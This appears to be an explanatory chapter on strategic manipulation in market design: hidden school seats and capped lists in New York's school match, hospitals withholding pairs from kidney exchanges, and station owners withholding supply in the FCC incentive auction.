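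Later events fit this prediction but do not prove it. Townsend Harris, one of the most sought-after selective schools, admitted 216 students through the match in its first year and 346 three years later. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, say that many other popular programmes also declared more seats. Some of the increase may have been real growth. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, found that the share of students who enrolled somewhere other than their assigned school fell from 18.6% to 11.4%. Fewer side arrangements and better assignments are both possible reasons for the fall.

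Sönmez (1997) proved in *Manipulation via capacities in two-sided matching markets* that no stable mechanism can entirely remove the motive to misreport capacity.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Hill | East | |
| Leo | East | Hill | |
| Mia | East | Hill | |
| East (2 places) | Kim | Leo | Mia |
| Hill (1 place) | Mia | Leo | Kim |

If East declares both its places, it gets Leo and Mia, Hill gets Kim, and every student gets their first choice. If East declares only one, it keeps Leo and rejects Mia, who applies to Hill. Hill drops Kim for Mia. Kim then applies to East, which drops Leo for her. Leo applies to Hill, which rejects him because it prefers Mia. East then offers Leo the place it hid. It ends up with Kim, its favourite, instead of Mia, and both girls lose their first choice.

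Without the spare place, East would have only Kim instead of Leo and Mia, which few schools would want. *Capacity Modification in the Stable Matching Problem* (Gokhale, Singla and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that when applicants propose, an employer that always prefers more workers to fewer cannot gain by hiding positions. The proof assumes that hidden positions stay empty. A city can therefore weaken schools' motive to hide places by controlling late admissions as well as by choosing a stable algorithm.

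Opportunities to gain by offering fewer positions also seem to be rare in large markets. In Roth and Peranson's data, no more than 32 of over 3,000 residency programmes in any year could have got better matches for their remaining positions this way under the new algorithm. Later theory by Kojima and Pathak shows that the incentive shrinks as a market grows, provided applicants' lists stay short. Hospitals face a similar temptation when deciding which patients to enter in a kidney exchange, which is a much smaller market.

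### How local rules changed the guarantee for students

The proof for students assumes that they can rank every school they like and that the order of their list gains them nothing except their preferred match. New York's version departed from this in several ways, including a limit of 12 programmes per list. More than 22,000 students filled all 12 lines in the first year.

The difficulty is easier to see with a shorter limit, so suppose Nora may list only two schools. She values Arts at 10, Bridge at 9, Central at 6 and being placed at a school she didn't choose at 0. If she applies, she has a 10% chance of admission at Arts and an independent 20% chance at Bridge, and Central is certain to admit her.

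| Nora's list | Arts | Bridge | Central | Unchosen school | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, Bridge | 10% | 18% | – | 72% | 2.62 |
| Arts, Central | 10% | – | 90% | – | 6.40 |
| Bridge, Central | – | 20% | 80% | – | 6.60 |
| All three, if allowed | 10% | 18% | 72% | – | 6.94 |

If Nora lists her true top two schools, she has a 72% chance of being assigned to a school she did not choose. Her best list omits her favourite school. If her chances changed, a different pair could become best, so no list is best for her whatever the other students do.

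Part of the truthfulness guarantee still holds when students can list only a limited number of schools. Haeringer and Klijn proved that a student who likes more schools than she can list should still rank the ones she picks in her true order, and that a student who likes no more than the limit should list them all in her true order. Pathak and Sönmez showed that raising the limit never creates new opportunities for manipulation. Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2023) point out that limits are nevertheless common in school and college admissions.

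In the first few years of New York's school match, between 22% and 30% of applicants listed 12 programmes, the maximum allowed. The cap could have affected at most these applicants, and some of them may have liked exactly 12. In their 2009 paper, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues argue that the cap did little harm, because students with full lists rarely went unassigned and about 1% of all applicants or fewer got their twelfth choice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because students who had given up a long shot to make room for a safe school would also rarely go unassigned.

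Another rule guaranteed students in the top 2% on the city's reading test a place in an "educational option" programme, but only if they ranked it first. These programmes are designed to take a mix of strong, middling and weak readers. A top scorer who preferred a selective school had to choose between the guaranteed place and ranking schools honestly. Families in general faced much the same dilemma under Boston's old mechanism, which was never strategy-proof.

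Between 1,900 and 3,600 students a year qualified for the automatic place. Of these, 22% to 36% ranked an educational option programme first, compared with 33% to 41% of other students. These figures provide no evidence that many top scorers misreported to secure the place, although these students also had better alternatives than most.

The city also ran the match more than once. Its specialised high schools, such as Stuyvesant, admit students by a separate exam. Everyone entered a first run for the ordinary schools, and students with a specialised offer chose between that and their ordinary one. The city then reran the match for everybody else. A student who had a specialised offer but preferred an ordinary school had to accept her result from the first run, when competition was greatest. Without the specialised offer, she would have been in the second run, after thousands of strong students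 had left. By the 2009 paper's estimate, between 365 and 816 students a year might have done better by not applying to the specialised schools.

New York nevertheless told parents to rank schools "to reflect your true preferences". This was good advice for most families, and much better than the old directory's. But it was not entirely right for students with more than 12 acceptable programmes, for some top readers, or for some applicants to the specialised schools. The residency match's organisers had made a similar mistake when they claimed that one procedure's guarantee applied to another.

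### Moves outside the ranked list

A family can rank schools honestly and still give false information that affects its priority. Where a school favours local children, a home address can affect a child's chances more than any choice of ranking. Forest Hills, a popular school in Queens, had 474 places in 2003–04 and gave priority to its own zone, which produced 352 applicants. If all of them had enrolled, 122 places would have remained for 2,937 applicants from elsewhere. Deferred acceptance takes these priorities as given, so the proof that honest ranking is a family's best strategy does not cover false addresses. The Forest Hills figures show a strong incentive to give a false address, but they don't measure how many families did so.

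Students could also try to get round the match by appealing. In the first year, just over 5,100 students appealed, and the city granted about 2,600 of the requests case by case. Around 300 appeals came from students who had received their first choice. Some of these families may have learned something new about the school, but others may never have ranked their real favourite first. The city later introduced a form with a fixed set of reasons for appealing, including a change of address, and required proof. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues doubted that many students could plan on winning a place by appeal once officials were screening out invalid claims.

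Schools can also promise an applicant a place before the match begins. The applicant then stays out of the match, and the school declares one place fewer. Sönmez proved in 1999 that no stable mechanism can always make such deals unprofitable. Early deals were the normal way to hire new doctors before the clearinghouse existed, and by the 1940s hospitals were typically signing students two years before they started work. Roth and Peranson estimate that very few programmes in the modern match could gain by reducing the number of positions they offer, and they count early deals as one such reduction.

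Seats that come free after the match create another way to game it. About 10% of the students whom New York assigns to a public high school each March have gone elsewhere by September, many of them to private or charter schools. Feigenbaum, Kanoria and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Matching in School Choice*, point out that students could easily exploit the seemingly fair rule of offering the empty seats first to those who have no place. A student who wants Arts but would settle for Bridge could list only Arts. She would then either get in at once or go to the front of the queue for any seat at Arts that opened up later. If she honestly listed both, she might get Bridge and lose her place in that queue. The two rounds together would reward a false list even if each were strategy-proof on its own.

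This is a theoretical warning, not a documented abuse. Feigenbaum and colleagues propose letting every student keep their first-round place as a guarantee, then running deferred acceptance again with the lottery order reversed. Students who had the worst lottery numbers in the first round get the best ones in the second, whether or not they already have a place, so ending the first round without one brings no advantage. Reversing the order also reduces the number of students who move. In simulations with New York's 2004–05 data, a second run moved about 7,200 students between schools with the original lottery order and fewer than 3,100 with the reversed order.

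## Why do hospitals keep patients out of kidney exchanges?

Transplant hospitals can hold back patients from a kidney exchange, much as New York's schools held back seats. Kidney exchange helps people with kidney failure who have a willing living donor but cannot accept that donor's kidney, because of blood type or because their immune system would attack it. Each such patient and donor form a pair, and two pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Almost every country forbids paying for kidneys, so without a swap the donor usually does not donate.

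A swap can also involve three pairs, with each donor giving to the next pair's patient and the last donor giving to the first pair's patient. Any such closed loop, including a two-way swap, is called a cycle. Surgeons carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor whose own patient had already received a kidney could back out. A three-way cycle therefore needs six surgical teams, and platforms rarely attempt anything larger.

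A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a patient they don't know and asks for nothing in return. That patient's donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. No donor has to give before their own patient has received a kidney, so the operations can be weeks or months apart. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that chains came to account for about 90% of transplants at the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the largest American platform.

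### The proofs for patients

The economists who helped set up the first platforms wanted to be sure that patients and their surgeons would report honestly. A patient might hope to gain by claiming that she could not accept certain kidneys, or by not mentioning a second donor. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005), in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, showed that a simple rule removes this motive if all exchanges are two-way and patients care only about getting a compatible kidney, not which one. The rule goes through patients in a fixed order of priority and guarantees each one a transplant if some set of swaps could include her and everyone already guaranteed one.

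Lying cannot get Ruth a transplant she would miss by being honest. Suppose she reports honestly and gets none. If she had instead rejected some donors or hidden one of her own, she would only have removed options. The chosen swaps do not involve her, so they would still be possible, and the patients above her would get the same result because they already had the best option for them. If some swap could then include Ruth as well, it would also have been available when she was honest, and the rule would have given it to her.

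The priority order does not reduce the number of transplants either. With two-way swaps, every matching that cannot add a patient without dropping another covers the same number of patients.

The incentive guarantee depends on the assumption that patients do not mind which compatible kidney they get. Tsukamoto (2026) notes that if they do mind, no mechanism for two-way exchange can at once be efficient, make honesty the best strategy and leave nobody worse off than before. If they don't, every mechanism with these three properties closely resembles the priority rule. American surgeons told Roth and colleagues that all compatible kidneys from healthy living donors work about equally well, but many European specialists thought that a closer tissue match made a kidney last longer.

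### When the hospital is the player

These proofs treat a patient and her surgeon as the player. As exchange spread beyond single hospitals, the directors of transplant programmes began deciding which pairs to register, according to Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*. Meanwhile, laboratories standardised their blood tests, which left patients and surgeons with less to misreport. Unlike a single patient, a hospital may be able to arrange swaps among its own pairs.

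Suppose hospital A has two pairs, a1 and a2, which can swap with each other. Pair a2 can also swap with b1, a pair at hospital B, but a1 and b1 cannot swap. The platform can arrange only one of these swaps, and either one produces two transplants. If it matches a2 with b1, hospital A gets one transplant, although it could have arranged two by itself. If A keeps both pairs off the platform, both its patients get kidneys and B's patient does not. No patient has misreported, so the theorem about patients still holds.

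Withholding doesn't reduce the number of transplants in this example, but it easily can. If there were a fourth pair, c1, that could swap only with a1, the platform could match a1 with c1 and a2 with b1, for four transplants. Hospital A cannot see other hospitals' patients, so it may match a1 with a2 itself to be sure of two transplants.

A platform could promise every hospital at least as many transplants as that hospital could arrange alone. This promise never lowers the total number of transplants when only two-way swaps are used. Three-way swaps make it possible for the promise to halve the total in the worst case, but the reduction is usually tiny. When Ashlagi and Roth simulated 16 hospitals with about ten pairs each, the promise reduced the average number of transplants from 88.8 to 88.1.

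The promise does not make full registration a hospital's best strategy, however. Ashlagi and Roth credit Roth, Sönmez and Ünver with a proof that no mechanism can always keep this promise, always leave no room for another transplant, and always make it best for hospitals to register every pair. Seven pairs are enough to show the conflict. Hospital A has four and hospital B has three, and each pair can swap only with its neighbours in this row:

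a1 – b1 – b2 – a2 – a3 – a4 – b3

Every swap uses two pairs, so at least one of the seven must miss out. If that pair is one of A's, A could hide a3 and a4 and swap them with each other. That would leave the platform with a1, b1, b2 and a2 in a row, and b3 on its own. To maximize transplants, it would have to match a1 with b1 and b2 with a2, so all four of A's patients would get kidneys.

If the unmatched pair is one of B's, B could hide b1 and b2 and match them with each other. The platform would then have to match a2 with a3 and a4 with b3, and all three of B's patients would get kidneys. Whichever pair the platform leaves out, one of the hospitals would have done better by hiding patients.

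A platform could make its rules strategy-proof for hospitals by, for example, arranging swaps only within each hospital, but then there would be little point in having a platform. Ashlagi and Roth proved that if a strategy-proof mechanism also ensures that each hospital's patients get at least as many transplants as the hospital could arrange alone, it cannot guarantee more than half of the possible transplants, or seven-eighths if it uses randomization.

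### Lotteries and credits

Designers have responded by weakening the guarantee or by spreading the rewards over time. Their proposals rely on some pairs being much more useful than others. Donors with type O blood can give to patients of any blood type, but type O patients can accept only type O kidneys. A pair with a type O donor and a type A patient is therefore easy to match, and a pair with a type A donor and a type O patient is hard to match. Two easy pairs produce two transplants if they swap with each other, but four if each swaps with a hard pair.

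Ashlagi and Roth propose a lottery that gives hospitals a bonus for registering easy pairs. In their example, hospital A has one easy pair and two hard ones, and the easy pair can swap with either hard pair. The other hospitals together have two easy pairs and four hard ones. If A hides its easy pair, the platform randomly draws two of the six hard pairs to match with the two easy ones. Hospital A can then swap its hidden pair with one of its own hard pairs that was not drawn. On average, 2.53 of its three patients get kidneys.

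If A registers all three pairs, the lottery guarantees a place to one of its hard pairs. The other enters the draw for the two remaining places with both of A's tickets, and A's average rises to 2.60. This small bonus makes registration the better choice.

The general result is weaker than strategy-proofness. A hospital does best on average by registering all its patients, to within a margin that shrinks as the number of hospitals grows, but only if the other hospitals also register all of theirs. The proof also requires that no hospital be too large. In simulations, hospitals never gained by withholding patients under the lottery. They did gain under a rule that simply maximised transplants, and when all 16 hospitals withheld patients under that rule, total transplants fell from 88.8 to 76.9.

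Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism*, get round the impossibility result by rewarding hospitals in later rounds. Let $k_i$ be the number of pairs that hospital $i$ expects to receive per round and $d_i$ the number it registers. Its credit balance $c_i$ changes at the start of each round as follows:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + 4k_i\,(d_i-k_i).$$

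The platform then considers all the ways of arranging the most transplants possible. It takes the hospitals in random order and favours those with positive balances over those with negative ones. A hospital that hides a pair ends up with $4k_i$ fewer credits and can gain at most $2k_i-1$ transplants in that round. In the long run, a hospital does best by registering everyone.

This proof makes the strong assumptions that each pair can match only in the round in which it arrives and that the platform knows how many pairs each hospital should expect. It also assumes that hospitals can hide pairs but cannot invent them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that rewards given at registration would encourage sham submissions, which the model does not include. The credits also depend only on the number of pairs, so a hospital earns as much for a hard-to-match pair as for an easy one.

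### What American hospitals did

Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence on what hospitals do. They combined records of every American kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 with data from the three largest exchange platforms. For the National Kidney Registry (NKR), they also had records of everyone registered from April 2012 onwards. Exchange transplants grew from about 400 a year to about 800 over the study period.

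Of all exchange transplants, 62% took place within a single hospital, outside the three platforms. Those hospitals often used donors who would have been more valuable elsewhere. They gave 22.8% of their type O kidneys to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the NKR. This can be justified when the patient's immune system rejects nearly every donor, which was the case for about half of these transplants at the NKR but almost none of those within hospitals.

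If each of these wasteful matches deprived one other patient of a transplant, bringing hospitals up to the NKR's standard would have produced about 250 more transplants over the seven years. Splitting patients into small groups causes a larger loss, because a small group contains few possible swaps. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this loss by simulating the NKR's daily operations at different sizes. At its actual size, the platform produced 0.51 transplants per donor. The median hospital, with an estimated nine donors a year, would produce only 0.16, and even the largest hospital programme would produce 0.42.

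On this basis, moving all exchanges to the NKR's level of efficiency would add about 500 transplants a year, or 63%. This figure assumes that hospitals' patients resemble the NKR's and that hospitals match their pairs in isolation. A more cautious estimate is 240, or 30%, which counts about 144 transplants lost at hospitals outside the NKR and 103 at the member hospitals that used the NKR least. Both estimates describe the market in 2012–14. Since then, the NKR has experimented with rewards for registering easy pairs, and a rival platform, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, has grown.

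These records do not show directly that hospitals hid their easy pairs, because Agarwal and colleagues could not see every patient each hospital might have registered. Hajaj and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that most centres withheld every pair they could match internally. In the 2012–14 data, hospitals seem to vary more. Of the five hospitals that performed more than 300 kidney transplants a year, one did not use the NKR, one hardly used it, one used it for 50–60% of its exchanges, and two used it for more than 75%.

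### Strategy, cost and paperwork

Some withholding is a sensible response to the platforms' rules. An easy pair at the NKR had about an 80% chance of finding a match. A hospital that registered two such pairs could expect 1.6 transplants for its own patients, but it could get two by matching the pairs with each other. Yet registering both pairs would have added about 2.7 transplants to the platform's total. Agarwal and colleagues call the number of extra transplants a submission makes possible its marginal product, and they argue that hospitals should receive rewards close to it.

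| Submission to the NKR | Chance of a match | Extra transplants made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pair | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Hard pair | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Altruistic donor, type O | 0.93 | 1.74 |

The figures for pairs cover patients who are not unusually likely to reject a kidney. Under the existing rules, hospitals received too little for their most useful pairs and too much for their least useful ones.

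This motive cannot explain why many small hospitals did not join at all. They were the least likely to find matches internally, so they had the most to gain from joining. But only about 30% of hospitals that performed around 50 transplants a year used the NKR, compared with 80% of those that performed around 250.

Cost is a better explanation. The NKR charged hospitals about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant, and exchange also requires extra testing and staff time. A hospital's revenue from a transplant was between $100,000 and $160,000, and its profit was probably far smaller. The total benefit of a transplant, including the patient's longer life and the savings on dialysis, was about $1.1 million. If registering a pair costs $10,000 and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000, the cost is a fifth of the transplant's value to the hospital but less than 1% of the total benefit.

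A hospital that stays out of a kidney exchange to save money is not gaming the matching rule. A strategy-proof rule would not bring it in, because the proofs assume that hospitals care only about how many of their patients get kidneys.

Other obstacles are not strategic. Ashlagi and Roth mention inconsistent compatibility tests, cumbersome registration and hospitals that did not collect the medical data some platforms required. In October 2010, consortia representing 77 transplant programmes entered only 43 pairs in the first matching run of a new national pilot programme. Ashlagi and Roth attribute the low number partly to withholding, but also to unfamiliar procedures and a wish to start small.

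The data do not show how strongly hospitals respond to better rewards, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributes. Across a range of assumptions, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the rewards alone would add 55 to 120 transplants a year. That is at most half of their cautious estimate of the total loss, so hospitals' costs probably matter at least as much as the matching rule.

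### False limits on what a patient can accept

Even a hospital that registers every pair can limit which kidneys its patients accept. At the NKR, doctors and patients could set minimum criteria for a donor in advance and refuse a match after the platform proposed it. Both powers are medically necessary, but they make it easy to misreport which transplants are feasible. Ashlagi and Roth point out that a hospital could obey a law requiring it to register every pair and still reserve its easy-to-match pairs for internal swaps by setting their acceptable travel distance to zero. The platform would then treat only swaps within the hospital as possible for those pairs.

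There is little direct evidence about refusals. Agarwal and colleagues had no detailed records of them, so they estimated failure rates by fitting their simulation to the NKR's actual results. In the best fit, a fifth of proposed transplants failed when doctors and patients reviewed them, and a fifth of the rest failed at the final blood tests, leaving about 64%. The estimate does not show how many refusals were medically sound and how many were strategic. Either kind hurts other patients, because one refusal cancels a whole cycle and usually ends a chain.

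A criminal case in Houston concerns the same sort of data, although it involves livers from deceased donors, not kidney exchange. In January 2026 a federal grand jury indicted John Stevenson Bynon Jr., a surgeon who had directed abdominal transplants at the Memorial Hermann hospital system, on five counts of making false statements (Associated Press, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he entered false information that made five patients ineligible for organ offers. Law & Crime reports that, according to the Justice Department, one entry specified that the donor must be a toddler weighing 300 pounds.

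Three of the five patients died, and the other two received livers after moving to other hospitals. According to The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records*, one of those who died had been ineligible for offers for about 149 days. Prosecutors say the patients, their families and some of the patients' care teams did not know about the entries.

The indictment gives no motive, so the case is not evidence that hospitals alter criteria for gain (MDLinx, *Doctor accused of faking records to block patients' liver transplants*). In a motion to dismiss the charges, Bynon acknowledged changing the criteria but said the patients were not healthy enough for surgery (Living Donors Online, *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records*). The case was still open in August 2026, when *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*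 (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reported that he was due back in federal court that week.

Whatever the court decides, the case illustrates a limit of the proofs for patients. They show that a patient cannot gain by narrowing the list of organs she will accept, but they don't cover what happens if someone else narrows it without telling her. Letting patients see their own criteria would be a simple way to check for this.

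### Points, subsidies and mandates

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a points system based on marginal products. A hospital would lose one point whenever one of its patients received a transplant, and the platform would stop a hospital's balance from falling too low. Hospitals would earn points only when a submission led to a transplant, to discourage sham registrations. The award would be the marginal product divided by the chance of a match, which compensates hospitals for submissions that fail. Using the table's figures, a hospital would gain a net 0.7 points or so when an easy pair found a match and lose about 0.9 when a hard pair did.

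They prove that rewards equal to marginal products give hospitals the best total result when a platform is large enough that its efficiency has levelled off, as the NKR's roughly had. They do not prove that a working points system would make full registration each hospital's best strategy. The details of the points system could matter a great deal. For example, a strict limit on negative balances gives hospitals a stronger reason to contribute, but it may also block useful transplants.

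Points also cannot compensate hospitals for everything they spend, because a platform does not produce enough transplants. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that Medicare and private insurers subsidise exchange through platforms as well. Insurers would have good reason to do so, since a transplant saves about $270,000 compared with dialysis.

The alternative is to require hospitals to take part, as Britain, the Netherlands and Canada did when Agarwal and colleagues wrote. American hospitals would not all have to use the same platform, since two platforms, each twice the NKR's size, would produce 0.547 transplants per donor, compared with 0.555 for a single national one. But a mandate would probably need an act of Congress, and Ashlagi and Roth doubt that legislators could easily dictate how hospitals treat individual patients.

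A mandate that is only partly enforceable could even reduce the number of transplants. Suppose the government bans internal swaps but cannot force hospitals to register their pairs. A hospital values each transplant at $50,000 and could match 30% of its pairs internally or 50% through the platform. Without the ban, it registers its pairs if the cost is below $10,000 per pair, which is the value of raising the chance of a match by 20 percentage points. With the ban, it registers them if the cost is below $25,000 per pair. Above that, it stops doing exchanges, and the patients it would have matched internally go unmatched.

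A subsidy that lowered the cost of registration would remove this danger, so a mandate works better with a subsidy than alone. Enforcement would still be difficult because hospitals could record internal swaps as ordinary donations, or register every pair with criteria that no outside donor could meet. A regulator would have to audit transplant records and acceptance criteria as well as the number of pairs each hospital registered.

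## What happens when one bidder owns several stations?

Hospitals can gain from a kidney exchange by holding back some of their patients. Television companies had a similar opportunity in 2016, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began its incentive auction. Wireless carriers needed more radio spectrum for smartphones, and television stations were using a lot of it to reach a shrinking audience. The FCC planned to buy some stations' licences, move the remaining stations onto fewer channels and sell the cleared frequencies to the carriers.

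Carriers need wide blocks of spectrum that are free of television over large areas. If the FCC had tried to buy every licence in such a block, any one owner could have held out for a huge price. Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, credit Evan Kwerel of the FCC with the solution, which was to let owners choose whether to sell but require stations that stayed on air to change channels if needed. A station on channel 48 could then move to channel 24 if the owner of channel 24 sold. Owners across the band would therefore compete to sell, and none would have a veto.

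Stations competed to sell spectrum in a reverse auction, and carriers competed to buy it in a forward auction. The clearing target, the amount of spectrum the FCC aimed to free, linked the two auctions (*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, 2017). When the carriers' bids did not cover the cost, the FCC lowered the target and tried again. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues give the sums for each stage in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (2025).

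| Stage | Clearing target | Stations asked | Carriers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

A station uses 6 MHz, so the final target cleared 14 channels. When the auction closed in March 2017, 145 stations had agreed to go off the air and 30 to move to a less valuable band. The auction left more than $7 billion for the Treasury.

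### How the descending clock worked

The reverse auction was a deferred-acceptance clock auction. Milgrom and Segal, who had advised the FCC on the design, named this type of auction in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2020) after the deferred-acceptance matching procedure, because no acceptance is final until the end. Leaving aside the option of moving to another band, the auction ran as follows.

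1. The FCC made each station an opening offer. A station that accepted was committed to giving up its licence at that price if the FCC needed it.
2. In each round, the FCC lowered a single base price, which started at 900. Each station's own offer was the base price multiplied by its "broadcast volume", a score that the FCC had published in advance.
3. Before lowering a station's offer, the FCC's software checked whether that station could still have a channel alongside all the stations that had quit or never entered.
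4. If it could, the offer fell, and the station either accepted the new price or quit for good. A station that quit stayed on the air and received nothing for its licence.
5. If it could not, the FCC had to buy the station, so its offer froze.

The reverse auction ended when every station had either quit or frozen. If the carriers then offered too little, the auction lowered its clearing target, which left more channels for television. Some frozen stations could then fit into those channels, and the prices offered to them started to fall again.

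Station $j$'s broadcast volume was

$$\varphi_j = 17.253\sqrt{\text{population}_j \times \text{interference}_j},$$

where the first term under the root is the number of people the station reached without interference and the second counts its potential conflicts with other stations. The FCC therefore offered more to stations that were likely to be valuable or hard to fit in. The constant set the highest volume at one million, which made the highest opening offer $900 million.

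The channel check was hard to compute because it involved more than a million restrictions on which stations could share a channel or use neighbouring ones, and no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. The auction needed about 75,000 checks. In simulations, the software solved more than 99% of them within two seconds. If it ran out of time, the FCC treated the answer as "no" and left the station's offer unchanged, which could cost the FCC money but could not hurt the station.

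A VCG auction would have needed far more precise calculations because its payments are differences between very large totals. Milgrom and Segal point out that with 2,000 stations, an error of 1% in one total would change a payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

### Why one station's owner should be honest

For an owner with one station to sell, this is an ascending auction in reverse, and bidding honestly is best for the same reason. If the station is worth $40 million as a business, the owner should stay in while the offer is above $40 million and quit once it falls below that.

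The owner only needs to know that its offer will never rise and that it can quit whenever the offer falls, not what other stations are worth or how the FCC decides whose offer to lower. This makes the auction obviously strategy-proof. Li notes that most bidders lacked the computing power to check the FCC's software, but they could see without checking it that honesty was best.

The proof assumes that bidders are "single-minded", which here means that each has one station to sell and only cares whether it sells and at what price. Many bidders controlled more than one. Aperjis, Ausubel and Baranov (2019), in *Supply Reduction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction*, counted 930 stations that entered from the UHF band, where the FCC was clearing space. Of these, 637 belonged to bidders that controlled at least two.

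### How withholding a station pays

Suppose the FCC has channels for only two of three stations, so it needs to buy one. One firm owns A, which is worth $10 million to it, and B, which is worth $20 million. A different owner has C, which is worth $90 million to that owner. All three stations have the same broadcast volume, so they receive the same offers, starting at $100 million.

If everyone bids honestly, C quits at $90 million and B at $20 million. That leaves no channel for A, so the FCC buys A for $20 million, and the firm gains $10 million. If the firm instead withdraws B at the start, B and C fill both channels as soon as C quits at $90 million, and the FCC has to buy A for $90 million. The firm then gains $80 million. It loses nothing by withholding B, because B would have stayed on the air anyway.

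Economists call this strategic supply reduction. It can pay even when the firm gives up a profitable sale, as an example from Doraszelski and colleagues shows. A firm owns two stations worth 100 and 300, and another owner has one worth 500. Only one channel is available, so the FCC has to buy two of the stations, and its opening offer is 900.

| | Firm honest | Firm withholds the 300 station |
|---|---|---|
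| Stations sold | 100 and 300 | 100 and 500 |
| Price of each | 500 | 900 |
| Firm's gain | 600 | 800 |
| Stranger's gain | 0 | 400 |
| FCC pays | 1,000 | 1,800 |

The FCC pays 80% more and closes a station worth 500 instead of one worth 300. The stranger gains 400 without doing anything dishonest.

More generally, suppose that honest bidding would sell both of a firm's stations at a base price of $s$. If the firm keeps station $L$ out and still sells station $H$, now at the opening base price $P$, it gains from withholding when

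$$(P-s)\,\varphi_H \;>\; s\,\varphi_L - v_L.$$

The left side is the extra money the firm gets for $H$, and the right side is the profit it loses by withholding $L$, a station it values at $v_L$. In the example, the gain is 400 and the loss is 200. A firm therefore gains most by withholding a station with a low broadcast volume and a high value, and selling one with a high volume.

Clock auctions of this kind are weakly group strategy-proof, but this did not prevent withholding, because the property rules out only plans that benefit every member of a group. When B withdraws early, A gains $70 million and B gains nothing, so the theorem still holds. In the second example, the withheld station loses 200. A separate owner would refuse to withdraw it without a side payment, but a common owner considers only the total. Milgrom and Segal acknowledge that their auction lacks the strong form of the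 property, which would also rule out plans that help some members and hurt none. The auction lacks this form because the losing stations' decisions to quit set the winners' prices.

### The investors

The FCC already limited how many stations a company could own in one city, but its rules were meant to preserve competition for advertising. They did not apply to low-power or non-commercial stations, and owners of failing stations could get exemptions. These stations could be important in the auction even if they were worth little as businesses, because they interfered with many others.

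Three private equity firms bought 48 UHF stations between 2011 and 2015 for at least $380 million. Newspapers reported that the firms planned to "flip" the stations by reselling them to the FCC for a quick profit. The firms sold 19 of the stations (40%) in the auction and another 26 (54%) to other buyers soon afterwards.

| Firm | Stations bought | Sold in auction | Profit on these | Sold soon after | Loss on these |
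|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocusPoint | 10 | 2 | $8.8 million | 7 | $19.4 million |
| NRJ | 15 | 7 | $527.2 million | 7 | $3.5 million |
| OTA | 23 | 10 | $402.0 million | 12 | $1.6 million |

This pattern is weak evidence of withholding. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that it is hard to explain as simple flipping, because more than half the stations were never sold to the FCC. But in their simulation of the final stage, the three firms sell an average of 18.7 stations with honest bidding and 18.5 with strategic bidding. The FCC needed far fewer stations at 84 MHz than at 126 MHz, so an honest speculator would also have been left with some unsold.

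The firms' profits don't prove that they bid strategically either, because honest bidding can also produce huge profits. In *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, the same economists say that one firm's 509% return would not have been possible without highly strategic bidding. But in one of their simulated auctions for Philadelphia, every owner bid honestly and the FCC still paid about $1 billion for stations worth $178 million to their owners.

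The bids are better evidence. Aperjis and colleagues compared the offers at which owners quit with the prices at which stations later changed hands. They found clear cases of owners refusing offers far above what their stations were worth. An owner who bids honestly has no reason to turn down a high offer from the FCC and then sell the station to someone else for much less. They single out OTA in Pittsburgh, where it had bought 11 stations, as possibly the most compelling evidence of such behaviour in any auction study.

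These investors were only a small part of the problem. They owned 48 of the 1,368 UHF stations that belonged to chains, and most of the chains had existed long before anyone planned the auction.

### What withholding may have cost

To estimate the cost of withholding, Doraszelski and colleagues first worked out what each station was worth to its owner. They estimated its cash flow from industry data and multiplied this by a factor based on past sales of stations. If the licence and broadcasting tower alone would have fetched more, they used that value instead. The average value was $51.1 million. Because the estimates were uncertain, they drew 100 possible sets of values.

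They then simulated the reverse auction in two ways. In the honest version, every station bid its estimated value as if it had a separate owner. In the strategic version, a company with several stations in a city could choose, for each one, whether to bid honestly or withhold it from the start. The economists tried every combination of these choices and kept the equilibria, in which no company could gain by changing its own choices. In total, they ran more than five million simulated auctions for each clearing target.

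| Clearing target | Honest payouts | Strategic payouts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $15.77 billion | $22.46 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz | $2.48 billion | $2.81 billion | 13.5% |

The strategic figures are averages over the equilibria. At 84 MHz, the increase ranges from about 8% to 19%, depending on which equilibrium the owners reach in each city. Withholding has a smaller effect at the lower target because the FCC buys fewer stations. The last few it needs are then close in value, so removing one does not raise the price much.

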